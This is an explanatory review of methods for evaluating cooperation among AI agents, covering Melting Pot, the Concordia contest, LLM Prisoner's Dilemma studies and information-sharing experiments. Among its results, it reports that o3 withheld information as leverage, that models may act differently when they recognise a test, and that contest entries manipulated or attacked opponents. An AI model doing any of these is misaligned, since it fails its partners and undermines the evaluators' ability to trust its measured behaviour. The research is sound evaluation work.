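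Clean Up was the main exception to the pattern. Only agents trained on group reward learned to do significantly better than random play there. All three selfish versions scored 0.0 with their training partners, but the selfish OPRE agents scored 330.6 among altruists. An agent can therefore do very well as a visitor without being able to sustain a public good with its training partners.

The retaliating bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma also seem to have failed to work as intended. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until shortly before the end. The selfish agents' low score with each other suggests that they usually defected, yet they earned six times as much among these bots as the agents trained on group reward. This may be partly because the bots retaliated against everybody, including each other, rather than just the defector. Raw scores also depend on how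 many encounters an agent has, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Universalisation, in which copies of one agent fill every place, revealed a different weakness. In a game where players keep two chemical reactions going, OPRE agents scored 237.9 with their training partners and 138.6 as visitors, but only 1.5 with copies of themselves. The agents had specialised, so no single one could do all the jobs.

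Leibo and colleagues trained each method only once per substrate, so chance may explain some of the differences between methods.

### Melting Pot 2.0 and the 2023 contest

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and allowed players to have different roles. They ran each training method three times. The method that had come last of the three in 2021 now came first, probably because they had added a component that rescales rewards. Agents trained on group reward still did worse overall, but they now had the best results in several games, including versions of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Training on group reward therefore did not make their earlier failures in those games inevitable.

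The new version also revealed problems with the scoring. Melting Pot converts raw returns to a scale from 0 to 1, usually with random play at the bottom and an agent trained directly on the test scenario at the top. In one coin-collecting game, random play scored so low that every trained agent looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. In some other scenarios, the agent meant to set the upper limit did no better than random play. In one kitchen scenario, random play scored highest, because the bots were competent cooks and a random player mostly stayed out of their way.

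*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used four of the substrates. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 hidden ones of similar types. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the 2023 Melting Pot contest used a hard-coded policy for each substrate. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes hard-coded policies by a team called Marlshmallows. In a game about claiming territory, the team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the sequence as a bot, and attacked the bots they could reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred red tokens, which stood for defection in the 2021 version. A second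 team, rookie, wrote that the retaliating bots in this game encouraged defection, which supports the suspicion that those bots failed to deter it.

Recognising one's own side is a coordination skill, and the rules allowed it. But although the organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, they ranked teams only by what their own agents earned. An entry could therefore rise by coordinating with its copies against everyone else.

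Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the results using the organisers' labels for which cooperative abilities each scenario required. High-scoring entries did particularly well in scenarios that required none of them, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The labels limit what the reanalysis can show about individual skills. For example, "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate them. The reanalysis still gives good reason to doubt that the ranking measured cooperativeness.

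### Joining a team of strangers

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to help teammates it has never met, without any prior agreement. Unlike an other-play agent, it can't assume its teammates followed the same learning rule, so it has to adapt to how they behave. In the lever game, it should pull lever 3 if its partner always does.

A good newcomer works out what the team is doing, finds what is missing, and does it. Melting Pot tests this in King of the Hill, where two teams of four fight for a hill in the middle of the map. The newcomer, called the focal agent, joins three bots against four bots from the same population. When its teammates stay near the hill, it should guard the least protected entrance. When they wait outside the opponents' base to attack them as they appear, it should help block the escape routes.

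If the newcomer were exactly as good as the bot it replaced, the teams would be equal and the average score would be 0. These are the 2021 results for two training methods and for random play:

| Teammates | V-MPO agent | A3C agent | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO bots that hold the hill | −55.4 | −535.4 | −603.8 |
| V-MPO bots that wait at the enemy base | −38.9 | −598.7 | −652.5 |
| A3C bots | 402.4 | −44.6 | −144.8 |

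The V-MPO agent was almost a full replacement when it played with either group of V-MPO bots, though it had the advantage of teammates trained by the same method. Its high score with the A3C bots is weaker evidence of teamwork, because the agent may simply have been a stronger fighter than they were. To separate teamwork from fighting skill, a tester could give equally skilled bots different plans and check whether the agent adapts its behaviour to each plan.

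### Telling an agent who it is playing with

Testers can also keep the counterpart the same and change what the agent believes about it. This matters most when the counterpart is a copy of the agent, because an agent that knows it faces a copy may act differently from one that doesn't.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar their counterpart was to them. Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, much as in CoopEval.

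Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, and never cooperated above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

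Kundu and colleagues propose a model that makes sense of the common pattern. Let b be the chance that the counterpart would make the same change of plan as the agent. Suppose both firms at the dock intend to leave on time, and one considers overrunning. With probability b the other would overrun too, and both would get 1. Otherwise, the first firm would get 5. It does at least as well by leaving on time if

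3 ≥ b + 5(1 − b), or b ≥ ½.

If b is 0, this is the ordinary reasoning behind a Nash equilibrium, and the firm overruns. If b is 1, the firm is choosing for both. GPT-5.4 mini often rejected this kind of reasoning, on the grounds that it had no control over the other player, and defected even at 100%.

The researchers told five models that the score reflected agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely recognised it as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In the basic experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

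The score's source still matters in practice because it determines how high the score is. The researchers calculated real scores for pairs of models and had the models play for payoffs between 1 (both defect) and 2 (both cooperate). The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores were based on how often two models gave the same answers to moral questions, and 1.02 when they were based on a very hard academic exam, where the models' answers differed more.

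If a tester tells a model that it is playing a copy of itself, the test measures the model's response to that information as well as its ability to cooperate. The information can also worsen results, as it did in Cat and Dog, where models relied more on conventions they didn't share. Running the test with and without this information would show how much it affects the result.

### Partners with personalities

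People differ in more ways than a few scripted characters can cover. *CollabBench* (2026) uses language models to simulate a wider range of partners in two cooperative games. In one, players search a house for objects, and in the other they cook together.

The researchers gave each simulated player a low, medium or high level of each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. Several language models then played these characters. The researchers grouped similar stretches of play, summarised each group as a profile, and dropped profiles that a model couldn't act out consistently. This left 15 profiles for each layout of the house or kitchen.

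Pairs that included a partner with a personality needed 9.3% more steps in the house and scored 23.1% lower in the kitchen than pairs with default partners. These results don't show that the tested agents adapted badly, because a hesitant partner also does less of the work. In a more informative condition, GPT-5.2 received its partner's profile and the principles for grading its manner. It then finished the house task in about 61 steps in either role, compared with 67 and 63 without this help. In the kitchen, it did better in one role and slightly worse in the other. Knowing the partner's personality in advance therefore helped only a little in these games.

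The simulated partners were more useful for training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding it for both finishing the task and treating its partner well. When they left out the personalities, the model still became more efficient but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

In a study with 15 real people, the fully trained model finished faster than the untrained one. People also found it more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic than a version trained only for efficiency, which they described as efficient but cold. These results are encouraging, but a sample of 15 people with an average age of 22 is too small and young to show whether the profiles resemble people in general. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partners and graded how well agents treated them, so the same misconception about people could have affected both the partners'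 behavior and the grades.

### What only people can show

An algorithm that does well with other algorithms may not do as well with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) give an early example in *Cooperating with Machines*. They compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games, and only one, S++, was among the best on all six of their measures. But S++ didn't consistently establish cooperation with people. S++ and people cooperated about as often as people did with each other, which wasn't often when the players couldn't talk.

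The researchers then added cheap talk and called the result S#. Before play starts, S# works out a set of strategies for the game, which the paper calls experts. It then repeats these steps:

1. It rules out experts that are unlikely to earn as much as it currently thinks is achievable.
2. From the rest, it prefers experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.
3. It follows one of them for several rounds and sends messages that describe what it intends to do.
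4. It adjusts its expectations according to what it earned.

Across three studies, 220 people took part in 472 games. The last study used Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. In that study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was human. S# used more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

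Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two people did. Crandall and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. Some people broke off cooperation once it was working, which almost always left them worse off, and some didn't do what they had said they would. Copies of S# almost never did either, so a test that used only copies would have missed both problems. The evidence covers only a few two-player games, in which both sides had to choose their messages from a fixed list. Language models now make free conversation possible, which gives people and agents many more ways to mislead each other.

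### Choosing a set of counterparts

A tester can't include every possible counterpart, and the choice affects which agent looks best. In the dock example, overrunning is the best reply both to bots that are always on time and to bots that always overrun, though the two look like opposites. If a tester used only those two visitor scenarios, always overrunning would average 3 and tit for tat 1.95. Adding the tit-for-tat bots narrows the gap to 2.47 against 2.3. Giving those bots double weight puts tit for tat ahead, by 2.48 to 2.2.

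Testers therefore have good reason to choose counterparts that require different responses, even if some look alike. The weights should reflect how often the agent is likely to meet each kind. If nobody knows this, as with the carmaker's share of traffic, testers can publish a separate score for each kind and show how the ranking changes with the weights.

Designers are unlikely to think of every way a counterpart might behave, so it helps to draw counterparts from sources that don't depend on one person's ideas. Crandall and colleagues took their 25 algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. *CollabBench* varied personality traits systematically and then grouped the results by how the players behaved, which is a good way to find characters that differ only in their descriptions. Hidden counterparts make it harder to tune an agent to the test. In the Melting Pot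 contest, however, the hidden scenarios came from the same classes as the public ones, so they didn't test how an agent would handle a kind of partner that the organisers had left out.

Testers should also check that each scenario rewards the skill it is meant to test. They can compare an agent that has the skill with one that lacks it, such as a conditional cooperator and an agent that always defects. If the defector scores higher with bots that are supposed to reward cooperation, the bots need fixing before anyone uses them to rank agents. If the agent will work with people, testers can then run a small study with human participants to check whether the ranking is the same with people as with bots.

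## How can a score be traced to a particular competency?

Suppose Amber's agent earns 43% of the available points across varied dock tasks and counterparts. Its developers can't tell from that number alone whether to improve its messages, its bargaining or its judgement of other firms. They could label each task with the skills it needs and compare the scores, automate part of the task so that fewer skills affect the score, or test one property of the agent at a time.

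### Labelling tasks by the skills they need

Suppose the dock tasks come in four kinds, and the agent's average scores are:

| | No bargaining needed | Bargaining needed |
|---|---|---|
| **No communication needed** | 80% | 60% |
| **Communication needed** | 70% | 50% |

The need to communicate lowers the agent's score by 10 points, and the need to bargain lowers it by 20. If the agent scored 30% instead of 50% on tasks that require both, the two demands would be harder together than their separate effects imply. But if the tester had only the tasks that require neither skill (80%) and the tasks that require both (50%), the tester couldn't tell how much of the 30-point drop came from each skill.

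The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, used this method on agents from 25 teams. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reported the results in December 2025. Concordia is a text simulator in which agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so differences between them came from the code the teams wrote around it, such as memory, calculations and sequences of prompts.

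The contest had five substrates, each with labels for the skills it was supposed to need:

| Substrate | What happens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub | Friends with different favourites choose where to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
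| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Strike | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Alliance | Two villages negotiate a pact against raiders, and the elders have to satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

The organisers chose the labels before the contest, so the results couldn't influence the choice. They then tested the final agents on 14 hidden scenarios, in both resident and visitor modes, and rescaled every score so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent".

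To estimate what each label cost, the organisers fitted a statistical model. In simplified form, it is

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = the agent's starting level + the effects of the task's labels,

where μ is the expected score. For example, if an agent would score 0.5 without a certain label, an effect of −0.6 lowers its expected score to about 0.35. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

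A second model estimated each agent's ability to meet each demand. The best agents differed most from the rational baseline in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These findings depend on whether the labels can be separated, and the table suggests that many can't. Every substrate except haggling needs persuasion, so an agent that seems bad at persuasion may just be good at haggling. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in the pub. Unless individual scenarios had different labels from their substrates, we can't tell from the data which of the three made the pub difficult. Five substrate averages are too few to separate eight labels without extra assumptions. Tešić and colleagues had the same problem when they reanalysed the Melting Pot contest.

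The organisers also made the ability estimates look tidier than they were. They kept only the labels associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. But an association with higher scores is evidence that a label may be wrong, and this rule discards that evidence. They showed ability profiles only for agents whose results the model predicted fairly well. For some of the others, guessing the agent's average score was more accurate than any model they tried.

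Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the practice set. Gemma also sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which could lower the score for any competency. Because every agent ran on one small model from 2024, the contest can't show which skills current models lack.

Even the ranking was unstable. An agent called MegaMind came first in the main evaluation, but when the top five agents and the baseline then played each other, it came last on the contest's main rating, below the baseline. The winner of that round had placed fourth in the main evaluation. Its designer had told it to look for common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

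### Automating part of the task

Testers can isolate a skill by removing the need for other skills from one task, rather than inferring it from many tasks. Yadav and colleagues did this in the experiment where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information. A public directory showed who held each piece. The best policy was to ask for everything missing, send everything requested and submit each task as soon as it was ready. Software that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of that total), and the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50%).

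With replies automated, a low score points to a lack of skill at asking and submitting. With requests automated, it should point mostly to unwillingness to share. If these were the only two causes and they multiplied, the product of the two scores would roughly predict the result of ordinary play. This is how that prediction compares with what happened, as percentages of the ceiling:

| Model | Replies automated (skill) | Requests automated (willingness) | Product | Ordinary play |
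|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.2% | 99.1% | 88.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 64.7% |
| o3-mini | 92.1% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5% | 70.5% | 53.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.3% | 18.6% | 17.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 25.6% | 86.4% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| o3 | 94.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.4% | 30.1% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

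For six of the eight models, the prediction is within ten points of the score in ordinary play. Gemini-2.5-Pro was both skilled and willing, Gemini-2.5-Flash was willing but unskilled, and o3 appears to have been skilled but unwilling. But o3-mini scored three times its predicted score, and GPT-5-mini scored twice its predicted score.

The likely reason is that automating requests doesn't isolate willingness completely, since agents still have to submit their own tasks. When requests were automated, o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with all of them when replies were automated. Withholding can't explain that drop, but the large number of requests might. In ordinary play, o3-mini's submission rate also fell, from 95% to 47%, when Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents. o3 submitted only 43% of its ready tasks when requests were automated,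 so part of its shortfall wasn't due to withholding either.

The models' private notes help tell them apart. A keyword search found mentions of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in the prompt. The second paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' earnings, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. These are the changes in completed tasks:

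| Model | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with a lack of willingness. Hiding information produced a large gain for GPT-4.1-mini, but the model still completed only 25 tasks, so the gain means less than it seems.

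Yadav and colleagues treat the spelled-out policy as a remedy for lack of skill, but it could also overcome reluctance, because it tells agents to send information when asked. That makes GPT-5-mini hard to classify, since it gained most from the policy even though its skill was already near the maximum. Unwillingness is a convincing explanation of o3's results because its notes and its response to the bonus both support it, but o3-mini's notes and response to the bonus do not support that explanation.

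Other researchers use the same approach to find where communication breaks down. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a "Builder" assembles a structure that "Directors" describe, each of whom normally sees only part of the goal. The paper reports that a single Builder with full information, running on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, completed almost every structure, so the building itself was not the main problem. Performance suffered when the agents had to talk to each other, even if they could see the private views.

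*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* divides communication further into three requirements: the format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must choose the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. The paper compares agents with an exact calculation of the best possible prediction, so a tester can see whether the format or the agents caused an error. If the format is at fault, for example because the dock's booking form has no field for the arrival time, a better model wouldn't help much.

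A tester can also supply the result of an earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) did this with models that process both images and text. It divided ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and scored the models without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with wrong answers. Correct answers removed 54% of the errors on the most cognitive tasks. Supplying only the most important answer achieved 84% of the gain from supplying them all. At the dock, a tester could tell Amber's agent what Birch's outside option is worth. If Amber then gets better deals, its agent was probably weak at modelling Birch rather than at making offers.

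### Testing one property at a time

Tilli's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which lists the properties of agents, gives four reasons not to rely on whole scenarios:

- **Simplicity.** Results from a bare Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to real situations. In a more realistic scenario, it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- **Framing.** Changes in wording can alter what a model does even if the game stays the same. Models have also probably read about the classic games in training.
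- **Weak pursuit of goals.** An agent that doesn't pursue its goals competently may cooperate by accident, which could make it look safer than it is.
- **Recognising a test.** Models may behave differently when they notice that someone is evaluating them, and a scenario unlike anything they do in ordinary use is easy to notice.

How well these objections hold up depends partly on the model, and recent evidence on framing is mixed. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models into cooperative tasks and changed only what the agents knew about each other. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions, although nothing in the tasks rewarded this. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced them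 with arbitrary ones, and disappeared when the researchers removed the labels. Kundu and colleagues, however, found that some modern models responded to information about similarity consistently across different games, payoffs and wordings.

The objection about weak goal pursuit has become less convincing since 2025, because the newer models almost always defect in CoopEval's single rounds, which looks like competent pursuit of the goal they were given. But the problem of models recognising a test may well get worse as they improve.

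Tilli proposes two kinds of research instead. In the first, researchers study how a property affects the outcomes of interactions. For example, prompting GovSim agents to ask what would happen if everybody fished as they did made the fish last longer. In the second, researchers measure how much of a property an agent has. A tester measuring only one property can use many short, varied tasks, which makes it easier to check that the result doesn't depend on a particular wording. Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment is close to this second kind. It isolates impartiality, which is on the Foundation's list, by changing only an irrelevant label.

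Testing properties one at a time doesn't remove the original problems, because a short task still has a framing and a model can still recognise it as a test. Tilli does expect some of these tasks to be easier to disguise. An agent may also show a property when that property is tested alone but not in a full multi-agent task. In Malenfant's experiment, Claude Fable 5 nearly always checked facts for a scripted partner but usually didn't in the full game.

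The Foundation accepts part of this. Tilli writes that an agent may show a property in some groups and not in others, and that a badly defined or missing property could undermine the analysis. She therefore still uses scenarios to check predictions. Suppose that in short tests Amber's agent keeps 90% of its promises when doing so is to its disadvantage. A tester might predict that it will overrun at the dock on about 10% of mornings. If it overruns on 40%, the scenario provides evidence about the theory as well as the agent, because the tests have missed something, such as how the agent responds to a partner that overran first.

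### Predicting teamwork from games

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, April 2026) attempted this kind of check with 41 open-weight models. The study had each model play six economic games and combined its average behaviour in them into a "cooperative profile". Copies of the same models then worked on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents analysed data one after another and shared one budget, so a team that spent too much left less for the next.

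The researchers asked whether the profiles predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, after taking account of model size, scores on three standard benchmarks and other differences. Each number below is the predicted change in a score between 0 and 1 when a behaviour increases by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between models:

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
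|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort counts for everybody | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More contributed to avoid a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More given to the player's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More taken from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | unclear |
| More taken when others can impose fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More drawn from a shared pool for joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

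Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles robustly predict performance. The profiles do contain information about performance, but the table doesn't show that more cooperative models do better work. For example, models that gave more to their own group produced less accurate and less complete reports. Only the last row has the same sign for all three outcomes.

That row also needs care, because drawing less isn't always more cooperative. Two groups of five players draw up to ten tokens each from a shared pool of 200. A player's quality is its number of tokens divided by ten, and a group's output depends on its five members' qualities multiplied together, so one poor contribution can ruin it. If both groups produce enough, every player receives 20 minus the tokens it drew. If everybody draws six, output just passes the threshold of 50:

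1000 × (200 − 60)/200 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54,

and each player earns 14. If everybody draws ten, they succeed but earn only 10 each. If everybody draws five, output is about 23, so the project fails and each player loses 5. Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe high withdrawals as using up shared resources and sometimes as disengaging from the team. In this game, the second description is backwards, because players contribute by drawing tokens.

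The large numbers for the common resource probably matter less than they seem to. The two versions of that game differ only in whether players can fine each other, so a model that takes a lot in one is likely to take a lot in the other. A regression can then give the two behaviours large, opposite effects that mostly cancel out. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both, its predicted quality rises by only 0.13.

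The study also has only 41 models' profiles to compare, despite its 17,388 science runs, because a model's profile is the same in every run. The formula for predicting the science results does not account for other things that runs of the same model have in common, so the estimates probably look more certain than they are. Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, because a general ability that the benchmarks miss could improve both game play and reports.

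The games are appealing as a screening test because a round of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. But a screening test has to work on new models, so accurate predictions for models left out of the analysis would be better evidence than any of these numbers. One result from the games did not carry over to the science runs. Prompting models to think about what others believe and want brought their play in the games closer to the best group outcome, but it raised only completeness in the science work.

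### Judging the process as well as the outcome

Outcome scores can hide why an agent cooperated. An agent that has left the dock on time for a month may be keeping its promises, or it may be waiting for a morning when overrunning is valuable, and the two cases look the same until that morning. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores what agents do, the reasons they give and what they tell each other. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 mixed-motive games, with and without messages. Software scored the actions by fixed rules, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the stated reasoning, and a language model sorted the messages into 15 types.

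These are average scores out of 100 on the hardest games, which involve private information and depend heavily on language:

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

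The three models in the middle, which are built for long reasoning, scored highest for reasoning but much lower for messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". Developers can use the separate scores to see which skill to improve, which they couldn't do with a single total.

The marks for reasoning need to be read cautiously because a model's written reasons may not match how it reached its decision. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a mismatch is still informative, for example when a model states a cooperative intention and then defects. A judge may also favour long, orderly explanations, and here the judge was one of the competing models. The researchers report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge and when they made comparisons with human graders.

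These averages give less support to their claim that people are much more consistent than models across the three views. People's three scores span about seven points, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.5. Averages can hide inconsistency within individual games, but people's advantage over the best models can't be as general as they suggest.

People can also read the transcripts, as the *CooperBench* researchers did with 50 failed attempts. They used a language model to detect symptoms, such as one agent working from an outdated description of the other's code, but assigned the underlying causes by hand because these took more interpretation. Both kinds of reading suggest a diagnosis that an experiment can test. For instance, if an agent's low marks for messages reflect a real weakness, giving it better messages to send should improve its results.

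### When the scoring rewards spite

All these methods work only if a higher score means the agent did better at the task. That may not hold in a contest that rewards rank. Suppose Amber's agent has 20 points and Birch's has 21. Amber's agent could give up one point to block the dock at a moment when this makes Birch's agent lose five. It would then win the contest 19 to 16, but with a lower score than it had before.

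Caspar Oesterheld describes this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published in July 2026. Prizes proportional to points would avoid it, but he considers them impractical, partly because they would pay people just for entering. He suspects that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. It matters more in complex games and when few contestants have a real chance of winning. With only two contestants, one can rise in rank only if the other falls, whatever the game.

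His solution is to split the entries into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against agents in the other group and is ranked only within its own, so harming an opponent can't improve its rank. This gives organisers less information about each entry, because with 40 entries an agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also combine the two groups into one unofficial ranking, and contestants who cared about it would again have a reason to harm their opponents. Organisers could make this harder by publishing only the order within each group, but readers then couldn't tell a close second from a distant one.

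This incentive should be strongest in the last stage of the Concordia contest, where the finalists played each other for rank. The results don't show whether any finalist acted out of spite. But one team in the contest built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning and described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed most scenarios to reward mutual gains.
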